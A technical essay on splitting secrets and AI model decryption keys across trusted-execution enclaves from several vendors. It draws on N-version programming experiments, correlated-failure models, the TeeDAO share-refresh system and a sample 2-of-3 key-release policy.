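Suppose recovery takes at least two shares and AMD's enclaves hold one. An attacker who exploits flaws in those enclaves, steals AMD's signing keys or secures AMD's full cooperation still gets only that share. This protection depends on limiting the total number of shares held by each vendor's machines. If AMD machines hold three shares of a 3-of-5 scheme, a single AMD flaw can expose the secret, even if the machines are in three different clouds.

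If vendors' enclaves are frequently broken, the scheme needs a higher threshold. Suppose each of three vendors has an exploitable, unpatched flaw 30% of the time, and that these periods are independent. A secret held by one vendor is then exposed 30% of the time. A 2-of-3 scheme reduces this only to 21.6%, while a 3-of-3 scheme reduces it to 2.7%. Independence is doubtful, since Intel and AMD disclosed serious flaws in the same week of November 2026, with some fixes still pending.

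Flaws in different vendors' enclaves don't have to overlap in time, because a stolen share stays useful until the next refresh. Signal's designers counted on someone replacing a broken enclave type in time, which is a lot to assume given that eight months passed between the first report of Fabricked and AMD's notice. Refreshing the shares on a fixed schedule, without waiting for news of a flaw, would give an attacker less time to collect the others.

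If a key is split across vendors, a government that wants it must get several companies to cooperate, and any of them might refuse or go public. But Intel, AMD, Amazon and NVIDIA are all American, so the US government could give orders to all four.

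## What experiments on diverse software show about independent failure

Signal's designers assumed that an attacker was unlikely to break all three of their enclave types in the same period. Nobody has enough data on enclaves to test this, but since the 1980s software engineers have tested a similar assumption by having people write the same program separately and counting how often the versions fail together. The versions do so far more often than they would if their failures were independent, although combining them still helps.

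### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis of UCLA proposed in the 1970s, several teams write a program from the same specification without talking to one another. All the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority answer. If each of three versions fails on one input in a thousand, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways used a pair to control signals around Gothenburg.

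In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested statistically whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students could consult any reference book but could not discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers generated a new set for every program, because a common set might have filtered out the errors that several programs shared.

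They then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs. Each run produced 241 true-or-false results, and a version failed on an input if any result differed from that of a reference program, which had already been through several million tests. Twenty-three versions were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. The worst version failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%.

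To test independence, Knight and Leveson took each version's own failure rate, p1 to p27, and calculated how often two or more versions should fail on the same input by chance. The probability that none fails is

P0 = (1 - p1)(1 - p2)...(1 - p27)

A similar formula gives P1, the probability that exactly one version fails, and 1 - P0 - P1 is the probability that at least two do. The expected number of shared failures for a million inputs is about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The researchers counted 1,255, including two inputs on which eight versions failed. That is about 100 standard deviations above the expected number, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

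Some pairs of programs failed on the same inputs much more often than the total suggests. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs and one Irvine program failed on 936. If they had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one, but the Irvine program failed on all 323 of the inputs on which the Virginia program failed.

### The errors that coincided

The researchers found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved two or more versions. Simple slips tended to occur in only one version. For example, one programmer passed the wrong coordinate to a function, which caused 1,297 failures in that version.

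The shared faults were subtler. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not in limited-precision arithmetic. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and other programmers forgot one of the two cases when checking for this. That mistake caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version failed every time the second did.

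Knight and Leveson thought the programmers had misunderstood the geometry or the arithmetic in the same way. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. Location and experience did little to prevent shared faults. All the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed appeared in programs from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several mistakes that others had also made.

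Even so, majority voting helped. On average, a single version failed on 0.07% of inputs and a group of three on 0.004%. Based on the versions' individual failure rates, the figure for three would have been about 0.0001% if they had failed independently. Voting therefore made failures about 17 times rarer, rather than the several hundred times expected under independence. However, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

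### The dispute over the method

Avizienis and three former students objected that Knight and Leveson had not properly followed N-version programming. They criticised the "casual programming process" and the use of "classroom programmers", and said 200 tests were too few. They also argued that a six-page specification, which one student had implemented in 327 lines of code, left little room for diversity. In their own experiment at UCLA, teams had written a flight-control program in six languages. Only one pair of identical faults was found among the 82 removed before the programs were accepted.

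In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the students had tested their programs themselves and that the 200 tests were only an entry check. The students' programs also failed much less often than those in an earlier UCLA experiment, which had an average failure rate of 27%, although Knight and Leveson conceded that the UCLA inputs may have been unusually hard.

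Knight and Leveson objected mainly that the newer UCLA study had counted identical faults rather than simultaneous failures. Two programs can fail on the same input because of faults that look unrelated and are in different parts of the code. They also considered the UCLA designs practically identical, because the specification was 64 pages long and prescribed the algorithms.

Replication supports Knight and Leveson's finding. In a project led by NASA, students at four universities wrote 20 programs, which the researchers ran on 921,000 inputs. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* reports that the results again contradicted independence. One of the critics, John Kelly, was on the team. The critics' point about scale is harder to dismiss. These experiments used students and programs of a few hundred or a few thousand lines, whereas enclave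 firmware is much larger and written by professionals. Knight and Leveson also limited their conclusion to the program they had tested.

### Why separate programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained that programs written independently could still fail together because some inputs are harder than others.

For any input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on it. Littlewood and colleagues call this the difficulty of x. If X is an input chosen at random, the probability that two separately written programs both fail on it is

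P(both fail) = E[θ(X)]² + Var[θ(X)]

E[θ(X)] is the average difficulty, which is also the probability that a single program fails. Its square is the probability that two programs would both fail if their failures were independent. Var[θ(X)], the variance, measures how much the difficulty differs between inputs.

Suppose a program can receive only two inputs, each half the time. No program fails on the first, so θ(x1) = 0, but 20% fail on the second, so θ(x2) = 0.2. The average difficulty is 0.1, so if two programs failed independently, they would both fail with probability 0.1² = 0.01. But they never both fail on the first input, and they both fail on the second with probability 0.2² = 0.04. The second input occurs half the time, so the actual probability that both fail is 0.02, and the extra 0.01 is the variance of θ.

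Although the programmers in this example didn't copy from each other, when one program fails, the input must have been the hard one, so the other program's chance of failing rises from 10% to 20%. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. So in this model, programs written separately by the same kinds of people fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent, and in practice more often.

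When some inputs are harder than others, extra versions reduce failures less than they would if failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee analyzed a hypothetical population of programs that fail on 2 inputs in 10,000 on average. If failures were independent, five versions would be enough to bring the failure rate below one in a billion. With the variation in difficulty that they considered plausible, it took seventeen versions.

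Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods, such as different languages or algorithms. Each method has its own difficulty function, θA or θB, because an input that is hard for one may be easy for the other. The formula becomes

P(both fail) = E[θA(X)] · E[θB(X)] + Cov[θA(X), θB(X)]

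The last term is the covariance. It is positive if the two methods tend to have trouble with the same inputs and negative if one tends to do well where the other does badly. In the two-input example, method A fails 0% of the time on the first input and 20% on the second. Each of the methods below fails 10% of the time overall, but they combine with A very differently:

| Method B's failures on the first and second input | Both fail | Covariance |
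|---|---|---|
| 0% and 20% | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 10% and 10% | 0.01 | 0 |
| 20% and 0% | 0 | -0.01 |

Two programs written with the right pair of methods never fail together, which is better than failing independently. A vendor's own security record is therefore not enough to judge how much its enclave adds to the secret's protection. A slightly weaker enclave may be the better second choice if its flaws are in different places from the first one's.

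Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, apply the formula to deliberate attacks. Here x is an attack instead of an input, and θA(x) is the chance that it gets past defence A. Nobody can know this chance for every possible attack, so they suggest estimating it by category. For enclaves, the categories might be probes on the memory bus, malicious firmware and flaws in the program inside. Pairing AMD with Intel works well against attacks like BadRAM, which forged AMD's attestation but revealed little on Intel's machines. The pair works poorly against attacks that read the bus, because both vendors use the same method of memory encryption.

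### Versions written by AI models

Having several teams write the same program used to be too expensive for most projects. AI models can now write several versions cheaply, and two studies in 2026 examined whether AI-written versions fail independently.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents instead of students. They gave the original specification to 23 models in five agent systems and asked each for a program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the entry tests and then ran on a million random inputs. More than half of these never failed. The rest had 429 failures in common, compared with about 115 expected by chance.

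Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. To find the smallest circle that contains three points, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Changing the language or the agent often made no difference. Of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agents, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 for one program to 131 for three, and the paper calls this the strongest evidence so far that the technique is useful with coding agents. One very bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounted for more than half of all single-program failures, and a majority vote easily overruled it. But voting did not correct the common mistake when two of the three programs had made it. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed, while the others failed about 416 times on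 average.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Majority voting among five programs raised the proportion of problems solved correctly from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the request.

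Signal's SVR3 ran essentially the same program in all three clouds. The designer of a similar service could now have AI models write a separate program for each enclave type at little cost. This evidence suggests it would be better to use a different model for each program, though some bugs would probably still appear in more than one.

### Flaws shared between operating systems

In 2011, Miguel Garcia and colleagues searched roughly 15 years of entries in the US National Vulnerability Database for flaws that affected more than one of eleven operating systems. Several combinations shared few flaws, while systems from the same family, such as successive versions of Windows, shared many more. The team concluded that running different systems side by side could make a service harder to break into.

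These results are more encouraging than those from the experiments with students, and closer to the situation of enclave vendors, which are separate companies with their own large products. But the study counted shared flaws, and an attacker who wants several shares of a secret can also use unrelated flaws in different enclaves.

### An illustrative calculation for three vendors

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that in a given period each of three vendors has a 0.05 probability of a break that exposes its share. If the breaks are independent, the probability that all three happen is 0.05³ = 0.000125.

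Now suppose that 0.01 of each vendor's 0.05 comes from a common cause that breaks all three at once. Each vendor is still exactly as likely to fail as before. If the common cause does not occur, each has a probability of 0.04/0.99, or about 0.0404, of failing for its own reasons. The probability that all three break is then

0.01 + 0.99 · 0.0404³ ≈ 0.0101

This is about 80 times higher than with independence. For a 2-of-3 scheme, the independent figure is 3 · 0.05² · 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, and the common cause roughly doubles it:

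| Shares the attacker needs | Independent breaks | With the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| One vendor holds the whole secret | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.00725 | 0.0147 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.000125 | 0.0101 |

The common cause also changes which threshold makes sense. If breaks are independent, requiring all three shares instead of two makes theft 58 times less likely, which may justify the greater risk of losing the secret. The common cause reduces that factor to about 1.5, while losing a single share still makes the secret unrecoverable.

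Replacing one of the three with a vendor that the common cause does not affect would help much more. If that vendor also has a 0.05 chance of a break, independent of the others, the probability of losing all three shares falls to about 0.0006. The most valuable addition is therefore a product whose design differs from the others in the features they share.

In this example, a common cause behind only about 1 in 400 of each vendor's breaks would double the risk to a 3-of-3 scheme. Nobody could confirm by observation that the common cause was rarer than that. To be 99% confident that the chance of a triple break was below 0.000125 per period, one would have to watch for about 36,800 periods without seeing one, which is some 3,000 years if a period is a month. Butler and Finelli similarly conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that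 no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates required of programs on which lives depend.

### Where enclaves differ from the experiments

Knight and Leveson chose their inputs at random, but attackers look for inputs that cause failures. Attackers can also use a different input for each enclave and attack on different days, whereas a voting system fails only if several versions go wrong on the same input. Of the 27 programs in the 1986 experiment, 21 failed on at least one input. If each of those failures were a security hole, an attacker who knew them all could defeat all three programs in 45% of the possible groups of three, and at least two in 89%. By comparison, a group of three failed on only 0.004% of random inputs.

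The low rates of simultaneous failure in these experiments therefore don't show how secure split secrets are. Splitting protects a secret by making an attacker find a separate flaw for each product and use them all in time. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that guessing the different passwords of several servers takes many times the effort of guessing one, but a back door in software the servers share lets an attacker into all of them for little more effort than getting into the first.

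A deliberate search also makes shared flaws more dangerous. Someone who reads about an attack on one vendor's memory encryption will naturally try it on another's. The students' programs faced no such attacker, so a fault did not become easier to find when two programs shared it.

The programs in the experiment stayed the same for all million inputs, but vendors patch their enclaves, so an attacker can exploit a flaw only for a limited time. If a vendor's enclaves have one serious flaw a year and it stays open for 18 days, they are vulnerable about 5% of the time. If it stays open for eight months, as long as AMD took to publish its notice on Fabricked, they are vulnerable 67% of the time. Faster patching may therefore reduce the risk more than adding another vendor would.

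Repairs may also change how alike the products are. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may leave the versions less diverse. Something similar could happen with enclaves. When researchers publish an attack, every vendor can check its own product for the flaw and fix it. The remaining flaws would be those nobody has thought to look for, and several vendors may have overlooked the same ones.

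Finally, the students were forbidden to compare notes, but chip vendors read one another's documentation, hire one another's engineers and follow the same standards. A standard can have the same effect as the long UCLA specification, because it settles in advance how everyone solves a problem. For example, Intel and AMD use the same standard method to encrypt memory.

In other respects, the vendors' methods differ more than the students' did. A flaw in AMD's security processor, for example, has no direct counterpart in Intel's TDX. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, the covariance is probably high for attacks on memory and much lower for attacks on the surrounding firmware, so a single estimate of two vendors' independence would be misleading.

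## TeeDAO: moving shares as enclaves are patched or revoked

Operators of a service that must keep a secret for ten years should expect researchers to eventually break every enclave type it uses. Each time, someone must decide which machines may still hold shares and make the leaked shares useless. TeeDAO, a research system that Xu and colleagues published in June 2026, automates both jobs. A committee of enclaves of several types holds the shares, votes out members whose firmware a vendor has revoked, and gives the remaining members new shares. Signal's SVR3, by comparison, used a fixed set of three enclave types and changed a user's keys only when that user made a new backup.

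### An attacker who breaks one enclave after another

Share refresh is meant to defend against an attacker who collects shares over the years. *Proactive secret sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) proposed an efficient way to refresh shares periodically. This kind of attacker is now called a mobile adversary. *Efficient Dynamic-Resharing "Verifiable Secret Sharing" Against Mobile Adversary* (Alon, Galil and Yung, 1995) defines it as one that may control every holder at some time or other, but only a limited number in any one period. Later schemes, such as *CHURP* (Maram, Zhang and colleagues), which was designed for blockchains, also allow the set of holders to change.

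TeeDAO's committee has n = 3t+1 nodes, and the attacker may control at most t of them at a time. Any k = t+1 shares recover the secret. With four nodes, t is 1 and two shares are enough. The attacker is limited to fewer than a third of the nodes because the protocol the nodes use to agree on decisions has to work even if the attacker's nodes send different messages to different nodes.

An attacker who controls only a node's host can delay or block its messages but can't read its share. An attacker who also breaks the enclave gets the node's share and signing key, and can then vote and send false messages in its name. Xu and colleagues count both kinds of compromised node towards t when they consider whether the service keeps working, but only nodes with broken enclaves leak shares.

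### From revocation to readmission

Take a committee of four nodes, each with a different type of enclave. Node 3 runs on CSV, the confidential virtual machine of the Chinese chip maker Hygon. (CSV is a commercial product, and CNCF (2025), a foundation for cloud software, describes an attestation system in production on it.) When Hygon revokes node 3's firmware version, the following happens:

1. Each enclave regularly downloads the vendors' signed lists of vulnerable versions and compares them with the versions that the other members have reported. The download passes through the host, which could block it. If a member's status can't be refreshed for too long, the enclave marks it as expired, and the committee can suspend it.
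2. An enclave that finds node 3's version on the new list sends the list to the committee's current leader, which proposes to remove node 3 and attaches the evidence.
3. The other members check the vendor's signature for themselves and vote. A decision needs 2t+1 votes, here three out of four. If the leader's proposal lacks valid evidence, the members reject it and choose a new leader after a timeout.
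4. The remaining nodes compute new shares of the same secret. Clients who make a request in the meantime may get a message telling them to try again.
5. Once its operator has patched node 3, the node presents a new attestation report. Every member checks it and votes on readmission, and the others then help node 3 to compute a current share.

A member can also accuse another of breaking the protocol, with the offending signed message as evidence. If the evidence is invalid, the accuser goes on the list of suspects instead.

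The vote replaces the administrator, so an attacker can't add machines to the committee by stealing the administrator's password. But if a committee of four removes one node, the remaining three can't tolerate any further fault, because tolerating t faults requires n = 3t+1 nodes. An operator would want a spare node ready to join as the old one leaves.

### A refresh in small numbers

Suppose the secret is 7 and the four nodes hold points on the line 7 + 3x, in arithmetic modulo 11. An attacker has stolen node 3's share, 5, before its removal. Each of the other three nodes picks a random line through zero, say 3x, 5x and 7x, and sends every remaining node that line's value at the node's position. The three lines add up to 15x, or 4x modulo 11, so the new shares lie on 7 + 7x:

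| Node | Old share | Sum of the values received | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 (removed) | 5 | none | none |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 2 |

The new line still crosses the axis at 7. If the attacker now breaks node 2, its new share of 10 is useless with the stolen 5. One honest contributor is enough, because even an attacker who knows two of the three random lines can't work out the total change.

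Node 2 must delete the values it received as well as its old share. If it keeps those values, which add up to 8, the attacker can subtract them from the new share to get the old one, 10 - 8 = 2. Combined with the stolen 5, this gives the line 7 + 3x and the secret. *Pivot* (2026), a design for splitting the key of an oblivious pseudorandom function (the tool SVR3 used to check PINs), therefore has honest servers erase all such temporary data along with their old shares. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) applies the same kind of refresh to the keys of ML-DSA, a signature standard designed to resist quantum computers.

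When node 3 returns, it needs the value of the new line at position 3, which is 6. The other nodes can't send it their shares, since any two would reveal the secret. They first add a random line that is zero at position 3, for example 2(x - 3). Their shares at positions 1, 2 and 4 change from 3, 10 and 2 to 10, 8 and 4. These new values fall by 2 per position, so node 3 can work out that its own value is 6. If it extended this line to position 0, it would get 12, or 1 modulo 11, instead of the secret. TeeDAO takes its method of refreshing, moving and recovering shares from COBRA, a 2022 system. *Byzantine State Machine Replication in the age of Blockchains* (Bessani, 2023), by one of COBRA's designers, outlines that system. The nodes also publish commitments, which let others detect a false share.

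### What a refresh cannot repair

If the attacker had stolen 5 from node 3 and 2 from node 2 in the same period, they would know that the secret is 7. A refresh changes the shares but not the secret, so it would not help. The owner would have to replace the secret, as Secret Network did with its seed, but this would not protect data already copied. A stolen signing key would work until everyone stopped accepting the matching public key.

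A refresh also does not help while the attacker is still inside an enclave, because the attacker gets the new share too. Two breaks therefore count as simultaneous if the attacker still has access to the first enclave when they break into the second, even if the two exploits happen months apart.

TeeDAO relies on vendors to disclose vulnerabilities. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that attestation can't detect unknown flaws and assume that vendors will eventually publish them. In the months before AMD's notice on Fabricked, a TeeDAO committee would probably have rated its AMD nodes as trusted, and anyone with the exploit could have collected each new share from them while looking for a flaw in a second enclave type.

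Restoring machines to a clean state on a schedule, even without evidence of a break-in, can shorten such stays. Messadi, Gerber and colleagues (2025) do this in Naboris, a system for long-running services in enclaves, and combine it with software updates. A restart removes an attacker's malicious code from the node, but if the flaw is in the chip and has no fix, the attacker can exploit it again.

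### The prototype

Xu and colleagues built TeeDAO in 10,353 lines of C++ and ran it on Intel SGX, Intel TDX and Hygon CSV. They used HotStuff, an existing agreement protocol, and wrote their own version of COBRA's secret sharing on top of it. They compared TeeDAO with HotStuff alone, which doesn't hide the data, and with the original COBRA, both running on ordinary servers without enclaves.

With 61 nodes, TeeDAO stored 1.8 times as many one-kilobyte secrets per second as COBRA when running on TDX, and 1.6 times as many on SGX. These rates were only 20% and 18% of HotStuff's. Xu and colleagues attribute COBRA's low speed mainly to its more complex agreement protocol and to frequent locking in its code. TeeDAO's advantage therefore reflects a better implementation. Every node in that test had the same type of enclave, so the result doesn't show that mixing vendors is fast.

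They tested mixed committees only at four and seven nodes:

| Committee | Writes per second | Reads per second |
|---|---|---|
| 4 SGX | 20,200 | 115,100 |
| 4 CSV | 22,500 | 120,100 |
| 4 TDX | 36,100 | 122,800 |
| 1 SGX, 1 CSV, 2 TDX | 25,100 | 121,000 |
| 7 TDX | 33,500 | 62,700 |
| 2 SGX, 2 CSV, 3 TDX | 20,700 | 61,200 |

Mixing enclaves from different vendors slows down writes because all members take part in agreeing on them, so the slower enclaves delay the rest. Reads need no agreement and barely slow down.

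Moving the shares of 1,000 stored secrets to a new committee took 2.4 seconds with four TDX nodes, 5.5 seconds with the mixed committee of seven and 36 seconds with 31 TDX nodes. Large committees take much longer because most of the time goes into generating the random polynomials. A small committee is fast enough to refresh its shares every hour, far more often than vendors publish revocations.

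All of these figures come from a network with round trips under 0.1 milliseconds, as in a single data centre. Messages would take longer between servers spread across several cloud providers. Each write would then take longer too, because the agreement protocol needs several exchanges for each decision, although the servers can process many writes at once.

TeeDAO can also compute on the shares with secure multi-party computation. On TDX, with four and seven nodes, it added less than 10% to the running time of most test programs, including AES encryption and a search for the shortest path through a network. Logistic regression, a simple kind of machine learning, took up to 18% longer. These percentages are relative to the same multi-party computation without TeeDAO, which is already much slower than running the program normally, so they don't include the slowdown from multi-party computation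 itself.

### How many enclave types a committee needs

TeeDAO's security argument assumes that flaws in different enclave "implementations" are uncorrelated. Xu and colleagues define an implementation as a specific version of a particular type of enclave. Taken literally, this means that flaws in two successive versions of SGX would be uncorrelated, which is hard to believe. Three types of enclave (SGX, TDX and CSV) would also be too few, even if their flaws were independent.

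If an operator spreads 3t+1 nodes over three enclave types, at least one type must have t+1 or more nodes, because three types with at most t nodes each would total at most 3t. Those nodes together hold enough shares to recover the secret, so a single flaw in that type can expose it. With four types, the operator can keep every type at t nodes or fewer, for example with one node of each type in a committee of four.

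By the same reasoning, the committee can survive the loss of any j types at once only if the j largest types together hold at most t nodes. The j largest of m types hold at least j/m of the 3t+1 nodes, so j(3t+1)/m can't exceed t, and m must be greater than 3j. The committee therefore needs at least four types to survive the loss of one and seven to survive the loss of two.

TeeDAO does have a placement rule, which every change of membership must satisfy. The paper calls it a "type-count bound" but gives no number. Its argument that the service keeps running relies on the rule to stop a common flaw from affecting more than t nodes, and no rule can guarantee that with three types. Neither of the mixed committees in the experiments meets the condition:

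| Committee | Shares that recover the secret | Votes needed for a decision | TDX nodes | All Intel nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 nodes | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 nodes | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

In both, an attacker who broke TDX could recover the secret. The committee might also be unable to expel the TDX nodes, since the other nodes don't have enough votes. These were speed tests, and the result doesn't depend much on where the nodes are placed, but anyone who copied the layout for a real service would get less protection than the security argument describes.

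Counting SGX and TDX as separate types makes matters worse, because Intel certifies both. In each committee, Intel's nodes have exactly enough votes to make decisions alone, so an attacker who controlled them could decide who joins. An attacker with a stolen Intel key, like the one in TEE.fail, might not have to break into any existing node, because they could propose fake Intel nodes that would pass the attestation checks. The admission rule also mentions authorization, but the paper doesn't specify how it works. If authorization is lax, only the limit on each type restricts how many shares the attacker can collect.

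AMD's SEV-SNP is the obvious type to add next, but it may not be independent of Hygon's CSV. Hygon's first processors used AMD's Zen design, which AMD had licensed to a Chinese joint venture in 2016, and CSV resembles AMD's early SEV with Chinese encryption standards. The two companies have developed their designs separately since US export restrictions in 2019, so a flaw in AMD's recent firmware would not necessarily affect Hygon, though one in the original design might affect both. A cautious operator would count Intel's two types as one and treat AMD and Hygon as related until someone has tested them side by side. SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and CSV would then form only two independent groups. Amazon's Nitro would make three, and the committee would still need a fourth, such as Arm's CCA.

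An operator who can't find four independent types could raise the threshold. Since 2t+1 honest nodes should always be available, the secret could require up to 2t+1 shares instead of t+1. In the mixed committee of four, an attacker would then need three shares. Compromising the two TDX nodes would not be enough, but compromising all three Intel nodes would. However, losing both TDX nodes would make the secret unrecoverable. Computing on the shares would also be harder, because a threshold of three encodes each secret in a parabola, and multiplying two parabolas gives a curve that takes five points to determine, one more than the committee has. The higher threshold therefore suits stored keys better than general computation.

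Counting types also treats every pair of types as equally different. Lazarus, which Garcia, Bessani and Neves presented in 2019, chooses operating systems by scoring each pair. Bessani explains that it adds up the severity of published vulnerabilities that affect both members of a pair, then picks one of the least risky combinations that requires few changes. Applied to enclaves, such a score would penalise a committee for combining SGX with TDX. Unlike a fixed limit per type, it could also change as new attacks appear. But there are only a handful of enclave types with a few years of published attacks behind them, and a low score for a pair may only mean that nobody has yet tried the attacks on one type against the other.

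## Releasing a model's decryption key by quorum

TeeDAO's nodes evaluate candidate machines for their own committee. By contrast, the machine that runs an AI model is outside the group that holds the model's decryption key, and it needs the whole key to start. The model's owner can require a quorum, meaning that several key servers must each approve the machine before it can recover the key.

### Loading a 70-billion-parameter model

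Take a model with 70 billion parameters and two bytes for each, or 140 GB of weights. With a 2-of-3 threshold, the design works as follows:

1. The owner encrypts the weights under one random 256-bit key. AES-GCM, the usual method, can handle at most about 69 GB in one pass, so the owner encrypts the file in chunks. Each chunk gets a code that exposes tampering.
2. The owner splits the key into three Shamir shares and sends one to each of three key servers, after checking their attestation. One server runs in Intel TDX on Azure, one in AMD SEV-SNP on Google Cloud and one in a Nitro Enclave at AWS. The owner then erases the key.
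3. The encrypted file goes into ordinary storage, where anyone may copy it.
4. A machine with a confidential GPU starts the serving software, generates a fresh pair of keys and asks each key server for a random number.
5. The machine sends each server an attestation report that covers the random number and its new public key.
6. Each server that accepts the report encrypts its share to that public key and returns it.
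7. The machine combines two shares, decrypts the weights into the GPU's memory and erases the key.

The key servers and the machine exchange only the 32-byte shares and some kilobytes of attestation evidence. Fetching the encrypted file over a 10-gigabit connection takes 112 seconds, so another second for the quorum hardly matters. The key servers do nothing once the model is loaded, so the quorum adds no time per generated token. If two key servers fail, machines already running keep running, but no new machine can start.

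The key servers can refresh their shares without anyone re-encrypting the 140 GB of weights. If the key itself leaks, re-encrypting doesn't protect old copies, as with Secret Network's seed. Those copies remain useful to an attacker because a finished model's weights don't change.

### Key-release services in 2026

Companies already release keys based on attestation, though usually from a single service. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that cloud machines start and stop all the time, so different machines need access to the same long-lived secret. Five services offer attestation-based key release in different forms.

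Azure Secure Key Release keeps the key in Microsoft's key vault. Microsoft's attestation service checks the enclave's report and issues a signed token. If the token satisfies the key's release policy, the vault encrypts the key to the enclave. A policy can name several acceptable enclave types, but any one of them is enough to release the key. Microsoft's Managed HSM, the more protected kind of vault, requires a quorum of recovery keys, such as two of three, to restore the whole vault after a disaster, but not to release a key to an enclave.

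AWS's Key Management Service (KMS) accepts reports from Nitro Enclaves and from virtual machines with Amazon's virtual security chip. An enclave attaches its report to a decryption request. If the measurements match the key's policy, KMS encrypts its response so that only that enclave can read it.

Google's Confidential Space runs one container, a packaged program, on a locked-down confidential virtual machine. Google's verifier issues a token that identifies the container by its hash, and each data owner chooses which tokens its own key service accepts. Several owners can set separate conditions for the same program, which could collect a key share from each.

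Trustee, from the open-source Confidential Containers project, stores secrets and verifies evidence from Intel, AMD, Arm, NVIDIA and other hardware. The model's owner can run it anywhere and write its policy.

dstack, the toolkit that TEE.fail defeated, runs its key service in an enclave. A blockchain contract lists the programs that may receive keys, and the contract's owners can require several signatures to change that list. But this is a quorum of people rather than enclaves. Each replica of the key service holds the complete root keys, so breaking one replica still exposes everything.

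None of the five has k-of-n release as a standard feature. An owner can build it by running a separate service for each share and having the serving machine combine the shares they return. Google's open-source Split-Trust Encryption Tool does part of this by splitting a data key with Shamir's scheme and protecting each share with a different key service.

The owner needs to run a small key server in each cloud, rather than deposit one share each with the key services of Microsoft, Amazon and Google. AWS KMS, for example, would refuse a serving machine on Azure, which cannot produce a Nitro report. The owner's server at AWS can use KMS to recover its share after a restart, and can run a verifier such as Trustee's to check serving machines on other clouds. Using the cloud's key service for recovery gives an attacker a second way to reach each share. If the Azure server backs up its share in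 Microsoft's vault, a failure at either Intel or Microsoft can expose the share.

### Making different vendors' evidence comparable

A key server that checks both Intel and AMD machines receives reports with different fields, measurements and version numbers. RFC 9334, the Internet Engineering Task Force's attestation architecture, handles these differences by separating the verifier from the relying party, which here is the key server, so the check takes two steps.

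First, a verifier compares the raw evidence with endorsements and reference values. Endorsements are the manufacturer's assurances about the hardware, such as a certificate for a chip's key. Reference values are the measurements that the software's publisher expects. The verifier applies its policy for evidence and produces an attestation result. The key server then applies its own policy to that result, so it doesn't have to handle each chip's way of reporting its firmware.

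RFC 9334 defines these roles but no format for the result. A companion specification, which Trustee uses, sorts the findings into common categories such as hardware, executables and configuration, and rates each category as "affirming", "warning" or "contraindicated".

| Category | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | AWS Nitro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Intel's certificate, firmware and microcode versions | AMD's certificate, firmware and microcode versions | AWS's certificate |
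| Executables | initial measurement and four runtime registers | one launch measurement | measurements of the image and its parts |
| Configuration | debug setting in the report | debug setting in the report | measurements of zero reveal debug mode |

The same rating can reflect different amounts of evidence, and a policy that treats ratings as interchangeable ignores the difference. For example, a Nitro report contains no firmware version, so an "affirming" rating for its hardware means little more than that AWS vouches for it.

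RFC 9334 also describes two ways to deliver a result. In the passport model, a machine obtains a signed result from a verifier and shows it to anyone who asks, as with the tokens from Microsoft and Google. In the background-check model, the machine gives its evidence to the key server, which consults a verifier. If three key servers accept passports from the same verifier, whoever holds that verifier's signing key can approve any machine and collect every share. Each key server should therefore run its own verifier, preferably with different software, since a bug in shared code could make all three approve a machine they should reject.

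### A sample 2-of-3 policy

For the 70-billion-parameter model, the policy could look like this:

```
Key:        weights of model M, version 4
Threshold:  2 of 3
Servers:    A  Intel TDX, Azure
            B  AMD SEV-SNP, Google Cloud
            C  Nitro Enclave, AWS

Each server releases its share only if
  hardware:       affirming (TDX or SEV-SNP, minimum
                  firmware met, certificate not revoked)
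  executables:    affirming (serving image 4.2)
  configuration:  affirming (debug mode off)
  GPU:            affirming (confidential mode on)
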